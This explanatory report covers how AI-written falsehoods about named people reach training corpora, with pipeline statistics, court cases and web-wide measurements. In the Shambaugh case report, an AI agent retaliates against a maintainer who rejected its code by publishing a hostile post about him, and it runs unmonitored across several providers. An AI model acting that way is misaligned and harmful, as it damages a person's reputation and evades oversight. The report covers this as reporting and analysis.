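# Filtering AI-generated falsehoods about real people out of web training data

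## How a false statement about a person gets from a web page into a model

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Most of what it can repeat about the world, including living people, comes from its training corpus, the text its developers collect, largely from crawled web pages. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, language models have generated a growing share of those pages, and some of what they generate about real people is false. These false statements can enter the training corpus of a later model, which can then repeat them to users.

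Curators, the people who assemble a corpus, have four main ways to try to keep such statements out. They can look for a mark of origin, such as a watermark hidden in the wording or a signed record attached to the file. They can run an AI-text classifier, a program that estimates from the wording alone whether a machine wrote a page. They can use source ratings, which score whole websites for trustworthiness. Or they can remove copies and compare the dates on which a crawler captured each page. Marks, web addresses and capture dates are provenance signals, which are recorded evidence of where a text came from, when, or what produced it. All four methods also remove true statements, and a rare fact, one found in only one or a few documents, can disappear from the corpus.

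The example throughout is an invented person, Joan Tarrowby. She is 61 and keeps the books for a coach company in an English market town. Three web pages name her. In 2019 the local newspaper reported that she gave evidence at the trial of a swimming-club treasurer who had stolen £40,000. A club newsletter records that she swam the English Channel at 58. In 2024 a website of machine-rewritten local news ran a summary of the trial. The language model that produced it confused the witness with the defendant, so the summary named Tarrowby as the thief. The summary is synthetic text, meaning text that a language model wrote or substantially edited. The claim about the theft is a synthetic falsehood, meaning a false statement that originated in synthetic text, whoever repeats it later.

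### The pipeline

Most open pipelines start from Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and releases them for free in dated collections called crawl snapshots. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found an average of 2.74 billion page captures per snapshot across 71 snapshots. That is still far from the whole web. Baack (2024), who interviewed Common Crawl's director and main engineer for *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, explains that the crawler favours domains that many other sites link to, and that a growing number of publishers block it. The newspaper with the true account of the trial may well be one of them, while a site funded by advertising has less reason to block the crawler.

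Software then strips out the menus and page code and keeps the main text. About 58% of captures yielded at least 500 characters, the minimum Visokay and colleagues required for analysis.

Next, an address blocklist drops pages based on their web address alone. The list in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) covered 4.6 million domains, and a second rule scored each address for suspect words. *FineWeb2* (2025) used a blocklist to remove adult content. Blocklists remove very few documents, 0.9% in *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an open model, which describes a recent pipeline in unusual detail. There would be no particular reason to put a site of rewritten local news on such a list.

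The language filter removes much more. A small classifier estimates how likely each page is to be in English, and the pipeline drops pages that score below a threshold. In *FineWeb2*, about 40% of documents passed. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that 28.2% of the tokens in its sample of Common Crawl remained. The figures differ partly because the first counts documents and the second counts tokens, and text in many other languages breaks into more tokens than English does. All three Tarrowby pages are in English and pass.

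Rule-based cleaning filters documents by their form. In *Olmo 3*, limits on length removed 40.4% of the original documents, limits on symbols 22.1%, and a rule against internal repetition 12.5%. Further rules deleted individual lines with too many digits or with stock phrases such as "items in cart". If the only record of the Channel swim is a line in the newsletter's table of names, dates and times, a rule about digits may delete it. Rules of this kind would not remove the machine-written summary, which is five tidy paragraphs of prose.

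Deduplication then keeps one copy from each set of identical pages or near-duplicates (pages whose wording overlaps heavily). It cut the *Olmo 3* pool from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. If other sites publish reworded versions of the summary, those versions can count as separate documents and stay in the pool.

One stage of filtering is the quality classifier. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained theirs on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half a random sample of cleaned web pages, and kept the 10% of the pool that scored highest. The examples of good text that worked best were a set of instructions with answers, called OpenHermes 2.5, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Models trained on the resulting selection scored 41.0 on a set of standard tests, against 35.7 when Wikipedia supplied the good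 examples. OpenHermes is itself synthetic text, and the classifier in *Olmo 3* also learned from logs of conversations with ChatGPT, so pages written in a chatbot's even, explanatory style probably score higher.

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information, and scored both versions with three widely used quality classifiers. All three gave the rewrites higher scores on average. At a common threshold, rewriting moved 5% to 7% of documents from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier. The models underlying these classifiers process only 512 tokens at a time, so a false sentence far down a long page may not affect the score.

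Mixing determines how often the remaining pages appear in training. *Olmo 3* sorted its web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, chose a proportion for each topic by training many small trial models, and repeated the best-scoring pages. In one of its examples, the mix drops the bottom 40% of a topic and includes the top 5% seven times. A fluent false page can therefore appear more often than a clumsy true one. For Tarrowby, the topic weights have the opposite effect, since they strongly favour science and software.

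| Share of the original pool left after | Li and colleagues (documents) | *Olmo 3* (documents) | Mohri and colleagues (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English filter alone | – | – | 28.2% |
| All rule-based cleaning, English filter included | 19.9% | 15% | 13% |
| Deduplication | 13.7% | 3.8% | – |
| Quality classifier and final selection | 1.4% | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Mohri and colleagues give one figure for deduplication and the quality classifier together. The pipelines also differ in age and in the order of their steps, so the rows are only roughly comparable. In all of them, though, about 98% of the raw material never reaches the model. This gives Tarrowby some protection by chance, but true statements about her are removed at about the same rate as false ones. A false page about her is also more likely to get through than the overall figure suggests. In the pipeline of Li and colleagues, an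 English page that survives cleaning and deduplication has about a one in ten chance of selection, and a higher chance if its style suits the classifier.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. It adjusts the model's internal values so that each next token in the corpus becomes a little more probable. If the summary is in the corpus, "convicted" becomes slightly more likely to follow "Joan Tarrowby was". Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of texts so that it follows instructions and behaves well in conversation. Fine-tuning can change how a model answers questions about private people in general, but it includes no step for looking up Tarrowby in particular.

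No step in this sequence tests whether a statement is true. *FLUX* (2026) describes a similar pipeline and identifies two kinds of undesirable web text, noise and "semantically weak content". A fluent paragraph about a theft is neither. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran text and code through four public pipelines and concluded that curation selects documents for their format without checking whether the content is correct. The closest thing to a safeguard for individuals is a personal-data filter that the *Olmo 3* team applied to its collection of academic PDFs, where it removed 4.9% of documents. The filter checks whether a document is of a type meant for the public, so it excludes a bank statement but allows a false news story.

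### Machine-written and false are different properties

Removing synthetic text is not the same as removing falsehoods, as the pages about Tarrowby and two more pages show.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine-written** | An automated digest of the newsletter that gets the Channel swim right | The summary that makes her the thief |
| **Human-written** | The newspaper's trial report; the newsletter itself | A neighbour's forum post that repeats the theft story in his own words |

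An AI-text classifier separates model-written text from human-written text, but a curator trying to protect Tarrowby needs to separate false statements from true ones. The forum post repeats a falsehood that a model generated, but a person wrote the post, so a classifier that flagged it as synthetic would be wrong. Much true text is also now synthetic by the usual definition. Visokay and colleagues count a page as AI-generated if a model wrote or revised its text, which includes an accurate story that a reporter asked a chatbot to tidy.

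### Scoring a filter

Later sections use three numbers to describe how well a filter works. Suppose 1,000 pages name private individuals and 50 of those pages contain a synthetic falsehood. A filter flags 40 of those 50 pages and 19 of the other 950, for a total of 59.

- Sensitivity is the share of target pages that the filter catches: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of other pages that it wrongly flags: 19 of 950, or 2%.
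- Precision is the share of flagged pages that really are targets: 40 of 59, or 68%.

Precision depends on how common synthetic falsehoods are in the pages being filtered. If only 5 of 1,000 pages contain one, the same filter catches 4 and wrongly flags about 20, so its precision drops to 17%. An average snapshot holds 1.59 billion pages with enough text to analyse, and wrongly flagging 2% of them would mean about 32 million pages.

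For the same reason, the share of pages a filter flags is a poor estimate of the share it is meant to catch. If *p* is the true share, *s* the filter's sensitivity and *f* its false positive rate, then the flagged share is *q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). In the first example, the filter flags 5.9% of pages, and the formula gives the true share, 5%. The correction depends on accurate values of *s* and *f*, which vary with language, length and type of site. Visokay and colleagues estimate *f* partly from web snapshots taken before 2022, when models had written so little of the web that nearly every flag had to be a mistake.

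The numbers also depend on whether the classifier is scored on detecting AI text or detecting falsehoods. If machines wrote 250 of the 1,000 pages in the earlier example, including 40 of the 50 false ones, a perfect AI-text classifier would flag exactly those 250. It would make no errors in identifying AI text, but as a detector of falsehoods it would have a sensitivity of 80%, a false positive rate of 22% (210 of 950) and a precision of 16%. A vendor could honestly advertise the perfect score, but a curator who took it as a measure of truth would discard 210 accurate pages to remove 40 false ones.

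### Learned, retrieved or invented

Suppose a chatbot tells a prospective employer that Tarrowby is a convicted thief. The claim may have come from the training corpus, by the path described above. It may instead have come from retrieval, in which the system looks up web pages when it answers and draws on what they contain. Or the model may have generated it without any source. A model can produce fluent text about a person whose name appeared once or never in its training data, and when a question about a trial includes an unfamiliar name, the most likely next words may describe a defendant.

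Corpus filtering affects only what the model learns from its training data. The summary site stays online after a curator drops it from the corpus, so a search tool can still fetch it. Filtering also doesn't stop the model from inventing falsehoods. It could even make invention more common if it removes the newspaper report and leaves the model with a name but no information about the person.

The causes of a false answer are hard to tell apart from outside. An investigator can switch retrieval off and ask again to find out whether retrieval supplied the claim. Separating a learned claim from an invented one requires searching the training corpus, and Li and colleagues point out that even the developers of released models such as Llama, Mistral and Gemma do not publish their training sets. A false answer about a named person is therefore weak evidence that the corpus contained a false page.

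### Why people are a special case

Mohri and colleagues expect that a model would wrongly learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if its corpus stated this often enough. They argue that such false text is fairly rare. To check, they searched Common Crawl for documents matching exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each document supported or refuted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents supported the correct answer and 0.14 refuted it. In world religions, the averages were 5.89 and zero. Across the four subjects, supporting documents outnumbered refuting ones by at least ten to one.

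Tarrowby has no such majority. Only two pages cover the trial, one of them wrongly, and if the newspaper blocks the crawler, only the wrong one reaches the corpus. Most people, like her, have few mentions or none, so a single page can be a corpus's only source on some point about them.

Facts about people also change. The web snapshots in *Olmo 3* run from 2013 to the end of December 2024, and its copy of Wikipedia stops at March 2023. If the summary site corrected its error in 2025, that corpus does not include the correction. When Tarrowby retires, every page that gives her job in the present tense will become false even though nobody made a mistake, so a check for truth would need a date as well as a source.

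These errors can also harm an identifiable person, whereas a wrong capital only inconveniences whoever asked. Tarrowby can lose a job over a falsely reported conviction, and she may never learn why. Curators who tune a pipeline in the usual way are unlikely to notice the error. Li and colleagues, for example, chose among filters by how the resulting models scored on public tests of things like textbook knowledge and common-sense reasoning, and none of those tests would reveal an error about a bookkeeper in a market town.

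## Case reports: false statements about named people and where they came from

Joan Tarrowby is invented, but real people have been in her position, and several have gone to court. In some cases, a model wrote something false about a person and a website published it where a crawler could collect it. In others, a chatbot or an AI search tool gave a user a false answer about a person. To document the full training route, an investigator would need a false page, a false answer, and evidence that the answer came from training on the page. No case here includes all three. In the cases with the best evidence about a false answer, that evidence suggests the tool made the mistake while answering, which corpus filtering cannot prevent.

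### False pages

Many people contacted the Irish DJ and talk-show host Dave Fanning after his photograph appeared above the headline "Prominent Irish broadcaster faces trial over alleged sexual misconduct". The trial was real, but the defendant was someone else. Microsoft's web portal MSN featured the story, which stayed for hours on the default homepage of Edge browser users in Ireland. A New York Times investigation, also published in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald as *The life, death and rebirth of an AI-generated news outlet* (2024), traced the story to BNN Breaking, a news site based in Hong Kong.

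BNN's staff, mostly freelancers, put other outlets' articles into a generative AI tool, and BNN published the paraphrases. At first people checked the results for errors. Later the tool produced hundreds and even thousands of stories a day, far more than the staff could read, and BNN's founder, Gurbaksh Chahal, told one journalist to focus on the ones with many readers. The article behind the Fanning story did not name the defendant, because a court order forbade it. An employee confirmed that a chatbot had paraphrased that article. The reporters presume that the software matched the words "prominent Irish broadcaster" with a generic photograph of one, but BNN never explained the mistake.

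The story disappeared from both sites a day later. In January 2024 Fanning sued BNN and Microsoft for defamation in the High Court of Ireland, and BNN responded with an article accusing him of "desperate tactics in money hustling lawsuit". Microsoft ended its licensing agreement with BNN, which stopped publishing in April 2024 and deleted its content. Within about a week the same operation opened another site, TrimFeed, which it also shut after a reporter told Chahal that the investigation was about to be published. Fanning's suit was still open then.

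The original story may not have been able to teach a later model anything false about Fanning, because the error was in the photograph and text pipelines discard photographs. Unless a caption or image description named him, the remaining text would have been a paraphrase about an unnamed man. BNN's second article, which attacked his lawsuit, is a more likely source of damaging text because it was written about him. A monthly crawl can also easily miss a page that is online for only a day. If a crawl did capture the page, BNN's later deletion would not have removed it from the snapshot.

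However, Common Crawl favours sites that many others link to, and BNN was such a site. The Washington Post, Politico and The Guardian linked to its stories, and Google News often listed them.

The Fanning story was also falsely attributed to Kasturi Chakraborty, a journalist in India, who told the reporters that the software had assigned her name at random. One reader wrote to her, "You should be utterly ashamed of yourself." Unlike the photograph, a byline can remain after text extraction, and a curator might well take it as a sign that a person wrote the page.

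Scott Shambaugh was much less of a public figure when an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision, attacked him in February 2026. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib. Willison (2026) describes how a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to the library. The account appeared to run on OpenClaw, software for operating such agents. When Shambaugh rejected the change, the account replied with a link to a blog post about him. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post, which complained that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and accused him of "gatekeeping".

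A fact-checker could mark little of the agent's post as false. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that the project requires a person to take part in any new code contribution, and that he had set this task aside for beginners. So he did reject the code because software had written it. By his account, the post misrepresented his reasons. Still, about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally in places that linked directly to its blog rather than to his account. A model trained on the post would pick up a hostile description of Shambaugh more than a false fact. An AI-text classifier might remove the page, but a check of its factual claims could easily pass it.

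Shambaugh considers it self-evident that software wrote and uploaded the text. At first nobody knew whether a person had told it to. The operator later came forward anonymously and, according to a copy of Shambaugh's post on the Longterm Wiki, described the agent as a social experiment to find out whether it could contribute to open scientific software. They did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. The operator had also switched it between models from several providers so that no single company saw everything it did. It is therefore uncertain which model wrote the post, although it is certain where the post was first published.

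The technology news site Ars Technica, a more reputable source, then published more false statements when it covered the dispute. Its article attributed quotes to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written, including a warning that inaccurate content "can become part of a persistent public record". Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes.

Shambaugh's blog blocks AI agents. He guesses that the reporters asked a chatbot to collect quotes or write the article, and that it made some quotes up when it couldn't open the page. If he is right, this would be a real case of a model inventing statements because the true page was unavailable to it. The false quotes were hard to spot because they resembled his real opinions and a major outlet had printed them. After the article was withdrawn, Shambaugh could still link to an archived copy, so the quotes stayed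 on the web in at least one place.

### False answers

A German doctor's complaint against Google is the clearest case of a false answer about a person. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes how the doctor, a chief physician and professor at a university hospital until the end of June 2026, learned of the answer from a colleague on 28 August. It appeared when anyone typed his name with the word "Freistellung" (release from duties) into AI Mode, the part of Google Search in which a model writes the answer. The detailed text described his suspension, his criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which actually concerned a different former professor.

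The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google declined to act. A lawyer's letter on 15 September had no effect either, and searches with other terms produced similar texts. On 24 September the Aachen Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction barring Google from showing three versions of the answer (also reported in Schebitz, 2026, *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*). The doctor had sworn that the claims were untrue, and the judges already knew that the prosecution had involved someone else. They based the order on the doctor's general right of personality, which protects a person's reputation and is separate from the data-protection duty to keep personal data accurate.

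Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this kind of error entity conflation, in which true facts about one person become a false answer about another. Every page behind the answer may have been accurate and written by a human, in which case even a perfect filter against synthetic falsehoods would have removed none of them and would not have helped the doctor. The error probably came from retrieval, because AI Mode is a search feature, but Pfitzer does not identify the pages it used. A model can also mix up two professors who appear in its training data.

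The court thought that Google could easily have checked the statements, and that Google's own AI would have labelled them false if given the doctor's objections. There is no sign that anyone tried this. Even if the AI had responded that way, it would be only weak evidence that the model had not firmly learned the false claim in training, because chatbots often give way when a user contradicts them, whether or not the user is right.

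The Aachen judges relied on an earlier case from Munich. The plaintiffs there were two publishing companies rather than people, but the case has better evidence of how the false statements arose, because the court examined this closely. The statements had appeared in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that the judges found claims in the summaries that appeared in no source. On 28 May 2026 they issued a preliminary injunction backed by fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The official text, LG München I (2026), treats the summaries as Google's own content rather than mere search results. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026), published by the broadcaster DW, reports the same distinction.

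If no source contained the claims, the model added them. It may have learned them in training or combined pieces of different pages into something new. The details of the complaint suggest that it combined pages. According to PPC Land's (2026) English translation of the judgment, other summaries for searches containing the word "scam" warned readers not to confuse a company with another, "dubious" one, which looks like a mix-up between similar names. The summaries also changed while the publishers were still corresponding with Google. New search results or a manual fix would explain this more easily than retraining would, although such answers tend to vary between queries anyway.

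The statements in the American case are the most alarming, and much less is known about their origin. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over answers from Bard, the predecessor of its Gemini chatbot. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports his allegations that Bard portrayed him as a child rapist and a "serial sexual abuser convicted of assault", linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer, and offered arguments for executing him. Six months earlier, he had brought a similar suit, which he later dropped, over a Meta chatbot that falsely described him as a participant in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

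On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the Google case. At that stage a court decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a lawsuit, so the ruling does not establish what Bard produced or why. Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, and he says he learned this from the chatbot. Because no evidence had yet been presented, the judge would not rule out that Google's AI "can review and understand its own programming".

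A chatbot's explanation is very weak evidence of where a false statement came from. The model has no list of its training pages. When a user asks why it produced an answer, it generates a plausible explanation in much the same way as it generated the answer, and a question that hints at bias will tend to get a reply about bias. People have also written a great deal about Starbuck, who is a controversial public figure. The published facts are consistent with Bard having learned the accusations from a false page, retrieved them in a search, or made them up because its corpus contained so much angry writing about people like him.

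### Tracing an answer to a page

Suppose a chatbot calls Tarrowby a thief, and an investigator wants to know whether the machine-written summary of the trial caused this. The investigator needs to repeat the test with retrieval off many times, in different words, since a single answer may be a fluke. If the model keeps making the claim, it either learned it or is inventing it.

The investigator can separate those two by asking the same questions about people who do not exist. Suppose the model calls Tarrowby a criminal in 30 of 100 answers, and calls people with made-up names criminals in 20 of 100. With *a* as the rate for the real name and *b* as the rate for made-up ones, (*a* − *b*)/*a* estimates the share of the false answers about Tarrowby that depends on something in the corpus about her. Here the estimate is one third. It would be 93% if the rate for made-up names were only 2 in 100.

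Even 93% would not prove that the summary was the source of the false claim. The newspaper's accurate report also mentions Tarrowby alongside a trial and a theft, and the new model could garble that report just as the summary site's model did. The made-up names appear in no such report, so comparing them with Tarrowby's cannot show whether the new model learned the false claim from the summary or garbled the accurate report.

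A fine-tuned chatbot may also refuse to discuss private individuals even though its earlier training on the summary still has an effect. If the developer has released the version from before fine-tuning, the investigator can test that one. The investigator can also compare, without questioning the chatbot, the probabilities the model assigns to "the thief" and "a witness" as endings to the same sentence about her.

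Searching the training corpus shows whether the page was in it. This is possible only for the few models, such as Olmo 3, whose developers release their training data. The search has to cover the final selection, not just the raw crawl, and it has to catch rewordings and pages that mention "a local bookkeeper" without naming her. If a thorough search finds no page that makes the claim, the investigator can more or less rule out that the model copied it from one. If the search finds the summary, the model could have learned the claim from it, but this doesn't prove that it did.

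Copied mistakes are stronger evidence. If the summary had also misprinted the stolen sum as £14,000 instead of £40,000, and a model repeated £14,000 with retrieval off, the match would be hard to explain by coincidence, especially if no other page in the corpus had that figure. Mapmakers have caught copyists in the same way, by adding fake streets to their maps.

The most direct way to test whether a false claim came from a particular page is to train the model with and without that page and compare the answers. With a large model, this costs far too much for a single complaint. It is cheaper to train a small model, or to train an existing one a little further on the page, but the result may not apply to the chatbot that made the claim.

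Outsiders could run very few of these checks on the real cases:

| Case | What would help settle the route | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Fanning | A captured page whose text links him to the trial, and a model that repeats the claim with retrieval off | Anyone can look for the page in Common Crawl's public index |
| Quotes in Ars Technica | The chatbot session that produced them | Ars Technica |
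| Aachen doctor | A log of the pages AI Mode retrieved for the search | Google |
| Munich publishers | Answers from the same model with retrieval off | Google |
| Starbuck | Bard's training corpus and a working copy of the old model | Google |

Testing a current version of Gemini would not substitute for testing the old model in Starbuck's case, because the two were trained differently. His lawsuit could still reveal what Bard trained on. A case that survives a motion to dismiss usually moves on to discovery, in which each side has to hand over relevant documents, and those might include training records.

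### Who gets into the record

Court papers and dated web pages are good evidence that a false statement existed and harmed someone, but poor evidence of how often this happens, because whether a case is recorded depends heavily on who notices the statement. The German doctor found out only because a colleague searched for his name with one particular word. AI Mode generates an answer when somebody asks for it, so there was no standing page for him to come across. In Fanning's case, by contrast, the false story appeared on the homepage of Edge users across a whole country.

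The people in these cases also had resources that most people lack. Fanning, Starbuck and the doctor could go to court, and Shambaugh had a blog and reporters who wanted to talk to him. A bookkeeper who lost a job offer over a chatbot's answer would have little to show a lawyer unless they had saved the answer.

People are even less likely to report errors that flatter them, because they have little reason to complain. Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, reports a judgment of 12 May 2026 from the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, not yet final at the time, against a cosmetic surgery clinic. The clinic's website chatbot had described the two doctors who ran it as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held, and the doctors were on the defending side of the case. A false qualification can mislead patients as badly as a false conviction misleads employers.

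Collections of incidents have the same gaps. The entry on Fanning in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, draws on the same New York Times investigation. Without that investigation the case might not be listed, and counting entries mostly measures press attention. BNN received many complaints about errors, stolen material and invented quotes. But at its peak it published hundreds or thousands of stories a day, and nobody has reported what share of them contained a false statement about a named person. To estimate that share, researchers would have to check a random sample of all BNN's pages, including those nobody complained about.

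## Measurements of the web: how much is machine-written, and how much of that is false

Several groups have drawn random samples of the whole web. They mainly measured how much of the text was written or edited by language models. One group also checked facts on a small scale. None measured false statements about private individuals.

### Three estimates

Visokay and colleagues drew the largest sample, 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They ranked the domains in each snapshot by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to a domain. They split the ranking into six tiers, took every domain in the top tier and a random sample from the others, and picked pages at random within each domain. One AI-text classifier scored every page, and a second scored the pages containing English. After weighting the results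 to match the snapshot and correcting for the classifiers' errors, they estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or revised. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) drew 33 monthly samples between August 2022 and May 2025 from the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. They included no more than one page per site and used the oldest stored copy of each page. A commercial classifier judged the longest paragraph of each English page. By the first half of 2025, it labelled about 35% of newly published sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

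For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35% did.

| | Visokay and colleagues | Dolezal and colleagues | Bestvater and colleagues |
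|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Common Crawl | Internet Archive | Common Crawl |
| Pages counted | All with enough main text | Newly archived, one per site | All; then only those dated after ChatGPT's release |
| Languages | All | English | English |
| Date of estimate | August 2026 | First half of 2025 | July 2026 |
| Corrected for classifier errors | Yes | No | No |
| Share with AI text | 24% | 35% | 10%; 35% |

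### Why the figures differ

The estimates differ partly because Dolezal and colleagues measured what people were adding to the web, while Visokay and colleagues measured everything in a snapshot, including pages unchanged since 2012. Pew's two figures show how much old pages can lower the machine-written share.

The two 35% figures agree partly by luck, because they are more than a year apart and the share was rising fast in that period. Pew Research Center also notes in its methodology that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and that these pages are not a random subset. For example, a blog post usually has a date, but a hair salon's price list probably doesn't.

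Pew's 10% and the estimate of Visokay and colleagues both describe the stock of pages in the same archive, one month apart, so the difference between stock and flow cannot explain the gap between them. Both also rely mainly on the same free classifier. The gap is even wider for English, since Visokay and colleagues put the share among English-only pages at 32.8%.

Correcting for classifier errors closes little of the gap. The classifier flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT, which suggests a false positive rate near 1%, and it detects roughly 72% of fully AI-generated English text in benchmark tests. With these rates, the correction formula given earlier raises Pew's figure from 10% to only about 13%.

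Which text is classified matters more. Pew classified all the text on a page, including menus, while Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and applied their 500-character minimum. They calculate that without this step the classifier would flag 13% to 19% of English pages. They say this range brackets Pew's figure, but all of it is above 10%, so some of the gap remains unexplained.

The 24% is also less certain than its narrow statistical interval (22.9% to 24.4%) suggests. If a classifier flags more pages each year, the web may contain more AI text, or the classifier may be mislabeling more human text, perhaps because people have picked up chatbots' phrasing. Visokay and colleagues assumed that error rates shifted once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. When they let the false positive rate drift gradually in a small pilot, the final estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, depending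 on how freely the rate could drift.

Even under a stricter definition, a large share of new sites are machine-written. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) sampled 15 pages from each of 117,069 Common Crawl sites and counted a site only if most of its prose appeared to be machine-written. Among sites whose earliest sampled page dated from the first half of 2026, 20.9% qualified. They treat this as a lower bound because their classifier misses text from many of the newest models.

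The English-only figure is probably the most useful one for a curator. After a pipeline extracts the main text of a recent snapshot and applies an English filter, roughly one page in three contains some AI text. A corpus built from many years of snapshots would start with a smaller share. These studies did not measure what remains after deduplication and quality classifiers, and classifiers that score chatbot-style text highly could raise the share again.

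All these estimates except the one in *DeGenTWeb* include text that a model merely edited.

### Is machine-written text less accurate?

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web became less accurate as AI text spread. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to extract up to five checkable claims from each page, such as dates and statistics. Fifty people recruited online then looked for evidence in established sources. Each person checked the claims from five pages and labeled each claim "supported," "refuted," "not enough evidence," or "conflicting evidence." The error rate for a month was the share of its claims labeled "refuted."

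Across the 33 months, the correlation between the error rate and the amount of AI text was −0.19 (*p* = 0.27). Error rates were slightly lower in months with more AI text, but a correlation this weak could easily arise by chance. The study therefore found no statistically significant fall in accuracy.

The test was too small to rule out a moderate fall. Fifty people checked five pages each, with at most five claims per page, so they gave at most 1,250 verdicts. About a fifth of the assignments overlapped so that checkers could be compared, which leaves around 1,000 different claims, or 30 a month.

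Suppose 5% of claims on human-written pages are false, and 10% on machine-written pages. As the machine-written share grows from zero to 35%, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 6.75%. In a monthly batch of 30 claims, the expected number of false claims rises from 1.5 to about 2, while chance alone typically moves the count by more than one. The expected correlation between the machine-written share and the error rate would be only about 0.12, and a test with 33 monthly points would detect it roughly one time in ten.

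The study gives some reason to doubt that machine-written pages in general are four times as error-prone as human ones, but little reason to doubt that they are twice as error-prone. With 33 data points, a correlation of −0.19 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.50 to 0.16. If 20% of claims on machine-written pages were false, the expected correlation would be near 0.3, well outside that interval.

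Comparing AI-written pages directly with human-written ones would have been a stronger test than comparing months. Dolezal and colleagues made the direct comparison for tone, and found that AI-written pages scored about twice as high for positive sentiment.

Even a much larger version of the test would provide little information about people like Joan Tarrowby, because few claims on a random web page concern private individuals. If one in a hundred did, the study would have included about ten such claims, and all ten could have been false without noticeably changing the result.

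The scoring also hides this kind of error. A checker would need the newspaper's trial report to refute the claim that Tarrowby stole £40,000. If the report were behind a paywall, the right verdict would be "not enough evidence", which the study did not count as an error. General facts are easier to check because many pages state them, as Mohri and colleagues found with exam questions.

News articles often name people, and AI-generated ones appear more likely to contain false claims. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) checked 100 articles that a classifier had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. It found at least one hallucinated claim, meaning one that a model appears to have made up, in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. Typical errors included wrong statistics, misdated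 events and fabricated quotes. A fabricated quote is usually a false statement about a named person, as with the quotes falsely attributed to Scott Shambaugh.

A rough calculation shows what this could mean for a filter. Visokay and colleagues cite the same newspaper study as finding AI use in about 9% of articles. If the 41% applied to all of these, then out of 1,000 articles:

| | With a hallucinated claim | Without one | Total |
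|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as AI | 37 | 53 | 90 |
| Labelled as human | 46 | 864 | 910 |

Dropping every article labelled as AI would remove fewer than half of the articles with a hallucinated claim (37 of 83), along with 53 articles that had none. The real numbers could be better or worse, because the 9% includes articles that a model only partly wrote, while the accuracy check covered only those labelled as fully AI-generated.

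*Sem-Detect* (2026) reports fewer factual errors in AI-written academic peer reviews than in human-written ones, with an average of 0.03 to 0.17 hallucinated claims per review for various language models, against 0.32 for humans. One possible reason is that the models made fewer specific claims. A peer review can be vague, but a report of a trial has to give names and sums of money. A curator therefore can't apply the error rate from one kind of writing to the whole web.

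### Where little-known people appear

AI text is most common on the sites that attract the fewest links. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026 it appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top PageRank tier and 27.5% in the lowest. The top tier consists of several hundred domains, such as Wikimedia, Harvard and the Financial Times, while the lowest contains 90% of all domains. Differences in language, page length and domain ending (such as .com or .gov) do not explain the gap between tiers, which hardly changed when the researchers gave every tier the same mix of all three.

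The two lowest tiers include a dog-walking service in Louisville, a French roofing contractor and an Elks Lodge in Florida. Sites like these might name a bookkeeper or print a swimming club's results, so the pages that mention little-known people may be mostly in the part of the web where AI text is most common. This is an inference, since none of the web-wide studies recorded whether a page named anyone.

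The newspaper evidence gives it some support. According to Visokay and colleagues' summary of that study, AI use was concentrated in small local outlets, which are the papers most likely to report on someone like Tarrowby.

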